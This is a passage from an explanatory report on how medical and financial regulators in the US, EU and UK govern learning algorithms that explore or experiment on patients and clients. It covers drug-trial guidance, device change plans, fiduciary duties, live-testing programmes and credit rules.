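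The group also asks ICH to discuss Thompson sampling by name and to identify where changing patients' odds of getting each treatment is most useful. It suggests very rare diseases for which a treatment is expected to be highly effective. The people in such a trial may be a large share of everyone who will ever need the treatment, so their own results matter more relative to the trial's benefit to later patients. But in a small trial, a few lucky recoveries can shift the odds toward the worse treatment.

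The *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs* from EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, includes requests for more worked examples and for explicit recognition of platform trials. EMA passed the comments to the experts revising the draft. In the United States, comments were due by 1 December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

ICH's decision-making assembly did not finalise E20 when it met in June 2026. The guideline it did finalise was an annex on applying good clinical practice to trials with features such as remote visits and data from routine care, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*. The assembly met again in Prague on 17 and 18 November. GMP Publishing's news summary, *ICH*, lists a guideline on the stability of stored medicines among the outcomes but reports no decision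 on E20. Anyone planning a trial should check for a final version before relying on the draft's wording.

### Starting from what earlier patients showed

Thompson sampling is a Bayesian method that starts with assumptions about each treatment, called a *prior*. The FDA's January 2026 draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, briefly describes how Bayesian calculations can set the timing of interim analyses and the rules for adapting a trial, but it mainly covers how to judge at the end of a trial whether a drug works.

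The draft therefore does not exempt Thompson sampling, and researchers still have to decide before the trial what result would count as success. The draft also covers how to measure the prior's influence and test whether other reasonable assumptions would change the conclusion. ICH applies its own principles to adaptive trials whether or not they use Bayesian methods.

A prior can include results from earlier patients, which could reduce how much a system needs to explore. The FDA gives the example of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that it approved in 2022. The main analysis of the final trial included data from an earlier, smaller one. For children's trials, researchers can sometimes use results from adults.

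The FDA calls it critical to consider how relevant adult data are when researchers use them to estimate how well a drug works in children. Suppose 60 of 100 adults recovered on a drug, and 8 of the first 20 patients in a children's trial recover. The children's results alone give an estimated recovery rate of 40%. If researchers count each adult as a quarter of a patient, they add 15 recoveries out of 25, which raises the estimate to 51%. The second estimate is more reliable if children respond like adults. If they don't, a learning recommender could keep giving children the drug because it worked well for adults.

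Two cancer platform trials, GBM AGILE and Precision Promise, face a version of the time-trend problem when they use control patients who joined before a new drug entered the trial. Including these patients gives the trials more data, and their analyses use a Bayesian model to try to account for changes in outcomes over time. If the model describes those changes poorly, the comparison can still be biased.

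Regulators are most comfortable with rules that adapt to patients' results in early dose-finding trials. The FDA has designated one such method, the Bayesian optimal interval design, as fit for purpose in phase 1 cancer trials. Many of these trials do not assign doses at random, and predictable assignments are less of a concern because the aim is to find a tolerable dose, not to prove that one treatment beats another. For modern targeted cancer drugs, the FDA says it may be better to look for the best dose than for the highest tolerable one.

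### Ethics review and consent in the United States

A sound statistical plan does not replace ethics review. US federal regulations define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. The Common Rule covers research on people that the federal government funds or conducts. The FDA's regulations cover clinical studies of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them, so some studies fall under both sets of rules.

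Under both, an institutional review board must approve the study. The board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable compared with the expected benefits and the knowledge to be gained. Studies of new drugs and of devices that pose a significant risk generally also need an application to the FDA.

Researchers must normally tell participants that they are taking part in research, which procedures are experimental, what the foreseeable risks are and what other treatments exist. ICH's separate guideline on good clinical practice also calls for telling participants how likely they are to be randomly assigned to the treatment under study. With a learning recommender, that probability changes as the system learns, so researchers can't give a single figure, but they could state a range, such as 20% to 80%, and keep the probability within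 it.

Where appropriate, participants should also hear about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to stay in the trial. This is difficult in an adaptive trial because the changing odds of being assigned each treatment reflect findings that the monitoring committee is supposed to keep confidential. A modest shift in the odds may be too weak a finding to report. But if the odds of getting one treatment reach 95%, it is hard to argue that a patient would not want to know, and stopping the comparison may be better than keeping the findings confidential.

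A review board can waive consent for some research that poses no more than minimal risk, if researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver and the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare. An FDA rule that took effect in January 2024 allows a similar waiver for the studies the agency regulates. Some studies of reminders might qualify, but a study of insulin doses would be too risky.

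A separate exception allows research without consent in emergencies where patients cannot give it and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. Researchers have to consult the community beforehand and make their plans public. ESETT, the adaptive trial of drugs for prolonged seizures, used this exception because patients cannot consent during a seizure. So the law can allow an algorithm to influence patients' treatment without their consent, but only in narrow circumstances and with other protections.

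Under these rules, a company that takes no federal money and sells a general wellness app outside the FDA's control may be able to experiment on users without any ethics review. Whether review is required depends on who funds the work and what kind of product it is, neither of which reliably indicates how much harm an experiment could do.

### Products with changes agreed in advance

The FDA authorizes a particular version of a medical device, and a significant change usually needs a new application. A company selling a learning system that changed with every patient could not submit applications fast enough to cover the changes.

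In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve *predetermined change control plans*. Under such a plan, a company describes future changes when it first applies and can later make them without applying again. In its guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA asks that each plan include a description of the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The device must keep its authorized intended use after the changes.

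The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically and those that engineers make by hand, whether they apply to every user or only to one hospital or patient. So a device can keep learning, at least in principle. But a plan must be specific enough for the FDA to judge beforehand whether the changed device would remain safe and effective, and the company must test each change as the plan describes.

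Suppose a device recommends insulin doses, and its maker wants to update it every week. The maker's update plan could require each new version to pass a test on 5,000 past patient records before anyone uses it. If the new version recommended a dangerous dose for more than a set number of those patients, the device would keep using the old version.

This test controls how the system changes after seeing results, but not how it explores to get them. A weekly check could confirm that a new version was better on average without showing whether the device was right to give a particular patient 12 units instead of 10 because it had less data on 12.

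The FDA might allow a device to explore if every option it could choose was within the range already authorized for that patient. If 10 and 12 units were both acceptable doses, the device could vary between them and learn which worked better. The FDA would have to review this behaviour as part of the original device, and research rules could still apply if the company was also studying the effects of the doses. A change control plan would not let the device try 20 units to find out whether the limit was too cautious, because that would require a study.

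The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a similar provision. If a high-risk AI system continues to learn after going on sale, its provider does not need a new assessment for changes specified in the initial assessment. The provision does not permit the system to try unproven treatments.

### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

Article 60 of the AI Act, as passed in 2024, also sets rules for testing some high-risk AI systems on people before sale. It covers listed uses such as emergency patient triage and decisions about who qualifies for public healthcare, but not most medical devices, which have to follow the EU's existing rules on clinical investigations, including ethics review and consent.

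A provider must submit a testing plan to the national authority. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the provider can treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once, for up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and the provider must be able to reverse and disregard the system's decisions.

Article 61 requires participants' informed consent before the test. They must be told its purpose, length and conditions, and how to ask for the system's decision to be reversed or disregarded. They can leave at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the provider to delete their personal data.

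These conditions would allow some exploration but limit what a system could learn. An algorithm that waits six months for outcomes would get its first result as the basic testing period ended. In a one-year test that enrolled patients at a steady rate, only the first half of patients would have results before the test closed.

The reversal rule also protects patients less than it seems to. If a triage system puts a patient too low in the queue, a nurse can move them back to the front, but this does not undo the harm if their condition got worse while they waited. A system whose mistakes cause harm before anyone notices them therefore needs a limit on each choice as well as a way to overrule it.

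In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act to allow this kind of testing for more regulated products, including medical devices. That would close a gap between the two sets of rules, but developers would still have to meet the medical rules.

### Pilots that relax the usual rules

Some regulators let companies use AI on patients under supervision before the usual approvals are in place. In December 2025 the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot for digital devices that help manage chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. Participating companies can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, such as authorization before sale, while they collect data on patients' outcomes. The pilot works alongside a Medicare payment programme that rewards good results.

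TEMPO lets patients use a device earlier than they otherwise could, when there is less evidence for it. That is a kind of experiment, but it is not exploration by an algorithm, because a company can collect results from a device that treats similar patients identically throughout. If the company wanted the device to try less promising options on some patients, it should not treat acceptance into the pilot as permission. It would need to describe that behaviour to the FDA and check whether this requires ethics review and consent.

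Utah has gone further in letting software act alone. Under an agreement with the state that became public in January 2026, the company Doctronic uses an AI system to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled substances such as opioids. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can renew others in that class by itself. The system refers uncertain cases to a doctor.

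The review should catch frequent mistakes but could miss rare ones. If doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the next 10,000 renewals would include about 120 serious errors. The state would need to keep checking samples after the first 250 to rule out a rate that high.

The trial leaves very little room for exploration because the system can only renew a drug that a doctor has already prescribed. It cannot start a patient on a new drug or compare two treatments. It could explore by renewing some of the doubtful prescriptions it would normally refer to a doctor, as a lender might approve some applicants it would otherwise reject to learn whether they repay. But this would remove a doctor's review for the patients who need it most.

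## What do financial regulators require when a system experiments with clients?

A licensed investment firm or lender can often vary what it offers clients without the official approval that researchers usually need before testing a new drug on patients. Each offer must still meet the firm's duties to the client. These duties rarely mention experiments, but they limit exploration by requiring the firm to know or believe certain things about an option before recommending it.

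### One recommendation under four sets of rules

Suppose an app advises a client with $10,000 to invest. Its algorithm estimates that fund A would be worth $500 to her over the next year, after costs and an allowance for risk, and that fund B would be worth $460. Both match her goals and her tolerance for risk. The firm can see how fund B performs from published prices, but few clients like her have held it, and the firm wants to know whether they would panic and sell if its price fell. To find out, the app recommends fund B, at an expected cost to her of $40.

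A US investment adviser is a *fiduciary*, someone the law requires to act in another person's interest. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment firms, explained this duty in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019). It includes a duty of care, which requires an adviser to reasonably believe that its advice is in the client's best interest. Recommending fund B fails this test because the app's own estimates favour fund A and the knowledge gained will mostly help other people.

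It might pass if the client herself gained enough from what the app learned. *SEC Interpretation Offers Clarification on an Investment Adviser's Duties* (Williams and Lamb, 2019) divides the duty of care into three parts, one of which is to advise and monitor over the course of the relationship. If the app learned enough about this client from a year in fund B to improve her results by $10 a year for the next ten years, she would gain $100 at a cost of $40. The firm would need evidence for that estimate before recommending the fund.

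An adviser also has a duty of loyalty, which requires it to eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them clearly enough for the client to give informed consent. Learning at one client's expense to help others is such a conflict. The SEC does not accept a warning that a conflict "may" exist when it already does, so a firm that experiments every day could not rely on terms saying that it may run tests. The client's consent would not make fund B good advice either, because disclosing a conflict does not remove the duty of care.

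Brokers, who mostly earn money from transactions, follow a separate SEC rule, Regulation Best Interest. When a broker makes a recommendation to a retail customer, it must act in that customer's best interest. It must also understand a product's risks, rewards and costs before recommending it to anyone, so it cannot recommend an unfamiliar product to find out how it works. A broker would find it harder than an adviser to defend fund B by pointing to later benefits, because it generally has no duty to monitor the account afterwards.

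EU law seems to allow more. Firms that give investment advice must check that a product is *suitable*, meaning it fits the client's knowledge, finances, goals and ability to bear losses. Many products can pass this test for the same person, and both funds do here. But the firm must also act in the client's best interests and give her a report explaining how the recommendation suits her. If she already held fund A, the firm would have to show that the benefits of switching were greater than the costs, and by its own estimates they are not. Using an algorithm does not reduce the firm's responsibility for any of this.

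The UK's Consumer Duty covers lending and many other services as well as advice. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm. A firm would struggle to call a loss unforeseeable if its own algorithm predicted it. But under the Duty, firms should also test important communications where appropriate and check whether some groups of customers do worse than others, so a firm may need to run some experiments to comply.

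All four sets of rules would probably allow the app to choose at random between two funds that it rated equally. A firm could also argue that a $40 difference is too small to measure. If the yearly gap between the two funds' returns has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, an estimate of the average gap from ten years of prices has a standard error of about 1.6 points, or $160 on this client's $10,000. That uncertainty resembles equipoise and gives the firm a reasonable case for trying either fund. The argument fails if fund B looks worse because it charges $40 more in fees, since that loss is almost certain.

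### What the SEC's staff told robo-advisers

In February 2017, SEC staff published guidance for robo-advisers, which the law firm Morgan Lewis reprinted in *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017). The guidance offers suggestions, not new rules, on disclosure, questionnaires and compliance. It does not discuss systems that experiment with clients, but several of its suggestions would be hard for such a system to follow.

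The staff suggest telling clients that an algorithm manages their accounts, what assumptions it relies on, how it could go wrong and when people might override it. They also suggest giving key information before a client signs up. A firm whose algorithm sometimes picks a portfolio to learn from it could hardly describe accurately what the algorithm does without mentioning this. The staff also warn firms not to imply that they consider information they ignore. Calling an exploratory choice "recommended for you" could mislead clients in a similar way.

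The guidance on questionnaires suggests that firms consider whether the answers give them enough information to provide suitable advice, and whether the software flags contradictory answers. Robo-advisers often let clients pick a portfolio other than the one recommended. The staff suggest that the software explain why another portfolio may be more appropriate, perhaps in a pop-up box.

This protects clients but would interfere with a robo-adviser like the one Alsabah and colleagues modelled, which learns from the portfolios that clients pick. If a warning moved a client from 96% in shares to 60%, her choice alone would not show whether 60% reflected her own preference or the warning. The robo-adviser would have to record when it showed warnings and allow for their effect.

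On compliance, the staff suggest that firms test an algorithm before use and periodically afterwards, check that changes will not hurt client accounts, and tell clients about changes that may materially affect their portfolios. These suggestions suit software that engineers update a few times a year, but an algorithm that updates after every client could change thousands of times between checks. The firm could instead test and disclose the learning rule, along with fixed limits on how far it may move a portfolio, much as a medical device company agrees future changes with its regulator in advance.

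### The rule that would have covered the firm's own interests

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule that, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), was meant to prevent firms from using predictive technology to influence investors' behaviour in ways that benefit the firm and harm the investors.

The proposal would have applied to advisers and brokers whenever they used such technology in dealing with investors, even if they recommended nothing. A firm would have had to determine whether the technology took the firm's own interests into account and, if so, whether this put them ahead of the investor's. If it did, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect, not just disclose it.

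Under this rule, a firm would have had to examine what its algorithm was rewarded for. If the reward was fee income, the conflict of interest would be obvious. The conflict is less clear with exploration, where UCB's bonus for uncertainty produces information that helps the firm improve its service and attract more clients. If the bonus led the app to recommend fund B over fund A, the firm would probably have had to remove the bonus or explore only among funds that looked equally good for the client.

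The industry objected strongly. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group, complained of broad and prescriptive burdens that could discourage innovation and make it harder for firms to serve clients, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. The complaint about breadth had some force, because the proposal covered any "analytical, technological, or computational function", along with algorithms, models and similar methods (*SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*). A firm that used a spreadsheet to forecast a client's returns might have had to evaluate the spreadsheet for conflicts of interest.

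But a narrower rule could still have required firms to remove conflicts of interest rather than only disclose them. Disclosure works poorly for a learning recommender, because a client who knows that the system sometimes explores still can't tell whether it is exploring with her money today. If the firm has to remove the conflict, her protection doesn't depend on being able to tell.

On 12 June 2025, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. In its notice on *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the SEC said it did not intend to issue final rules and would publish a new proposal if it decided to act in this area. A new proposal would also require a new public comment period (Swan and Appelman, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*, 2025).

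The duties of care and loyalty still apply, and SEC examiners still review automated advice. Their priorities for 2026 included checking whether algorithms produce advice that fits investors' profiles and whether firms' practices match what they tell clients. Even without a special rule, examiners could therefore object to undisclosed exploration, though only at the firms they examine.

### Prompts to trade

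The withdrawn proposal would have made the biggest difference for app features that encourage trading without recommending anything specific. Regulation Best Interest covers recommendations, and a message such as "Your watchlist is moving" may not count as one, even if a bandit algorithm chose it from hundreds of versions because it produced the most trades.

An algorithm rewarded for trades can learn to make people trade too much, even if no one at the firm intends it. Massachusetts has used state law against app features that encourage excessive trading. In January 2024, the trading app Robinhood agreed to pay $7.5 million to settle the state's claims, including that it encouraged inexperienced customers to trade often.

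The UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tested such features by randomly assigning people to different versions of a mock trading app. It found in 2024 that push notifications and prize draws led people to trade more. Because the app was an imitation, the experiment didn't put anyone's savings at risk. A firm could run a similar test before letting an algorithm choose messages for real customers.

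In a May 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services, the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates EU market regulators, told firms that they must act in clients' best interests whether a person or an AI tool makes a decision, and that management remains responsible. It also called on firms to test and monitor their AI tools and keep records of how they use them. In a May 2025 report on digital engagement practices, IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, recognised that prompts and game-like features can help investors learn but can also push them towards unsuitable trades.

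Both documents apply general duties to new technology. Neither sets a numerical limit, such as a maximum expected loss for a client in a test, so the firm has to choose its own limit and defend that choice later.

### Testing on real customers in Britain

The FCA also runs a programme that helps firms try AI systems on real customers. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* distinguishes this programme from an earlier-stage service that provides computing power and artificial data. To join the programme, firms must have a well-developed system, have already done some testing and plan to launch within a few months. They also need any licences the activity normally requires.

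Seven firms joined the first group, including NatWest, Monzo, Santander and the lender Gain Credit. The FCA (2026) announced a second group of eight in April, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. Scottish Widows, a pensions company owned by Lloyds, is in both groups. The second group's projects include credit-score insights for consumers, AI agents that make payments, and *targeted support*, in which a firm suggests investments to groups of people in similar circumstances without giving each person full personal advice.

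A contextual bandit could suit targeted support, because the firm already sorts people into groups and could learn which suggestion works best for each group. But the announcement does not mention any system that learns this way, and most of the projects would be useful without exploration.

Each test has three phases. First, the firm and the FCA discuss the system and its main risks. They then check whether the firm's tests and safeguards address those risks. Finally, the firm runs the system with real customers and monitors it against the agreed measures. Advai, a company that specialises in testing AI, provides technical help. The FCA may ask for monitoring data and can suspend or end a firm's participation at any time.

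The safeguards vary by project, but firms must have a plan for dealing with harm. The terms do not limit how many customers a test can include or how much each could lose, and they do not mention asking customers for consent. A firm may have agreed such limits privately with the FCA, but customers have no way to check. Ending a firm's participation would stop the joint testing, but the FCA might have to use its ordinary powers to make the firm switch the system off.

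The FCA may also consider waiving or modifying some of its rules for a participant. That could help a firm whose safe and useful system conflicts with a requirement written for human advisers. But customers in a live test already face more uncertainty than others, so any protection removed by a waiver would need to be replaced. The FCA cannot waive equality or data protection law.

The first group joined in October 2025, according to Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's data science unit. The terms called for an evaluation report by the end of 2026, but the FCA now plans to publish it in the first quarter of 2027, after testing ends. So as of early December 2026, there are no published results on how customers fared.

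On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from the live tests. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a report by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the FCA publication's main subjects as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance, and keeping services running. Firms had asked for such guidance because they found it hard to apply existing rules to new situations, and the FCA has long said it will not write rules specifically for AI.

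Supervision may become stricter. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to act on problems it found at more than 200 firms. In November 2026, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop AI agents. The FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) reports that AI featured in 37% of recent applications to those services, up from 31% in 2025.

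### Can a lender approve people by lottery?

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age, religion and several other characteristics. Approving applicants at random takes none of these into account, so it is not discrimination in itself.

Random approval can even slightly narrow the gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose a lender normally approves 70% of applicants from one ethnic group and 50% from another. If it also approves 4% of rejected applicants at random, as the Nigerian lender did, the rates rise to 71.2% and 52%. The second group gets more of the extra loans in proportion to its size, but also more of the risk, because the lender expects borrowers approved this way to default most often.

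Safety rules can cause a less obvious problem. Suppose a lender has data on 2,000 loans to people with long credit histories but only 50 to people with short ones, and 10% of borrowers in each group defaulted. It lends to a group only if it is 95% confident that the group's default rate is below 13%, roughly the break-even point in the earlier example of a $1,000 loan at 15% interest.

| Credit history | Past loans | Observed default rate | Upper bound on default rate | Decision |
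|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2,000 | 10% | 11.1% | Approve |
| Short | 50 | 10% | 17.0% | Refuse |

The lender refuses the second group only because it knows less about them. If members of an ethnic minority are more likely to have short credit histories, the rule will exclude more of them, and the lender will never collect the data that would let them in. Under UK law, this could be indirect discrimination unless the lender could justify the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. US regulators have applied a similar test based on effects, but in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to drop it from its equal-credit rules. Some state laws may still apply such a test. The lender could find out whether its refusals were justified by making a few hundred carefully chosen exploratory loans.

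US lenders must also give rejected applicants the specific main reasons for refusal, or tell them how to get the reasons. They cannot simply say that an applicant failed their internal standards or scored too low. The rule therefore applies to random refusals but not to random approvals.

If a lender refuses people with high debts but approves 4% of them at random, it can truthfully tell the others that their debts were too high. If an algorithm randomly refuses people who would normally qualify, to learn about another use for the money, the true reason is chance. The lender can't truthfully blame an applicant's debts if others with the same debts got loans. It could honestly tell her that she was refused at random, but she could do nothing to improve her chances next time. A lender that wants to explore is therefore safer if it adds only random approvals to its usual policy.

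The same rule does little to discourage price experiments. If an applicant asks for a loan at 15% interest and accepts the lender's offer of 20%, US law generally doesn't count this as a refusal that needs an explanation. She may never learn that another applicant with the same record got 15%. Price tests can therefore be easier to run than random refusals, even though they are among the hardest experiments to justify ethically.

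EU law limits exploratory loans more directly. Under a consumer credit directive that applies from 20 November 2026, a lender may grant credit only if its assessment shows that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. Applicants whose applications are processed automatically can ask for an explanation and a human review. The directive does not set a percentage for "likely", so a lender might be able to justify a loan to someone with a 30% risk of default, but it could not approve people regardless of their assessment, as the lender in Nigeria did.

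### Should financial experiments need the same protections as drug trials?

None of the duties above requires a firm to get independent ethical review, set a stopping rule or ask for consent before it randomizes customers.

| Protection | Drug trial | Financial advice and lending | AI Live Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review beforehand | Ethics board | Not required | Review by the FCA, for firms that volunteer |
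| Rule for stopping early | Common in large trials | Not required | FCA can end participation, but the terms set no threshold |
| Customer's consent | Required, with narrow exceptions | Advisers may need consent to conflicts of interest, but not to random choice as such | Not mentioned in the terms |

The closest exception is the EU AI Act, a general AI law. Its consent rules for real-world testing cover systems that judge whether people are creditworthy, but only before the system goes on sale or into use. They do not cover systems that choose investments. University researchers who work with a lender may also need approval from their ethics board, but a lender running the same experiment alone would not.

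The case for requiring more protection is strongest for loans. A default can damage someone's finances for years, and borrowers cannot see that they are in an experiment. Under existing duties, regulators can mostly act only after customers have lost money. The firm also profits from what it learns and decides by itself how much risk is acceptable. Independent review exists to control this conflict of interest.

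Opponents of requiring a review board for every test can reply that financial firms run huge numbers of harmless tests, such as comparing two layouts for a statement. Under such a requirement, many firms would stop testing and impose untested designs on everyone. They can add that existing duties protect all customers, whether or not the firm chose their option at random, and that a rule discouraging random approvals could deny loans to people who would benefit, as many did in the South African, Nigerian and Kenyan trials.

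These objections are good reasons not to review every test, but they don't justify leaving the riskiest ones to the firm. A regulator could require review only when a firm knowingly gives customers an option it expects to be worse for them, or makes loans its usual policy would refuse. Rejected applicants would readily consent to a random chance of approval, but their consent would protect them less than review and limits on the size of each loan, because people who urgently need money may accept a loan they cannot repay.

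A stopping rule would also need to account for the delay before defaults appear. Suppose a lender plans 300 exploratory loans, makes 25 a month and counts a borrower as in default after three missed monthly payments. It would have made at least 75 loans before it could record the first default. If 30% of those borrowers were going to default, stopping then would be too late for more than 20 of them. A cap on how many exploratory loans are outstanding at once would limit the damage from the start.
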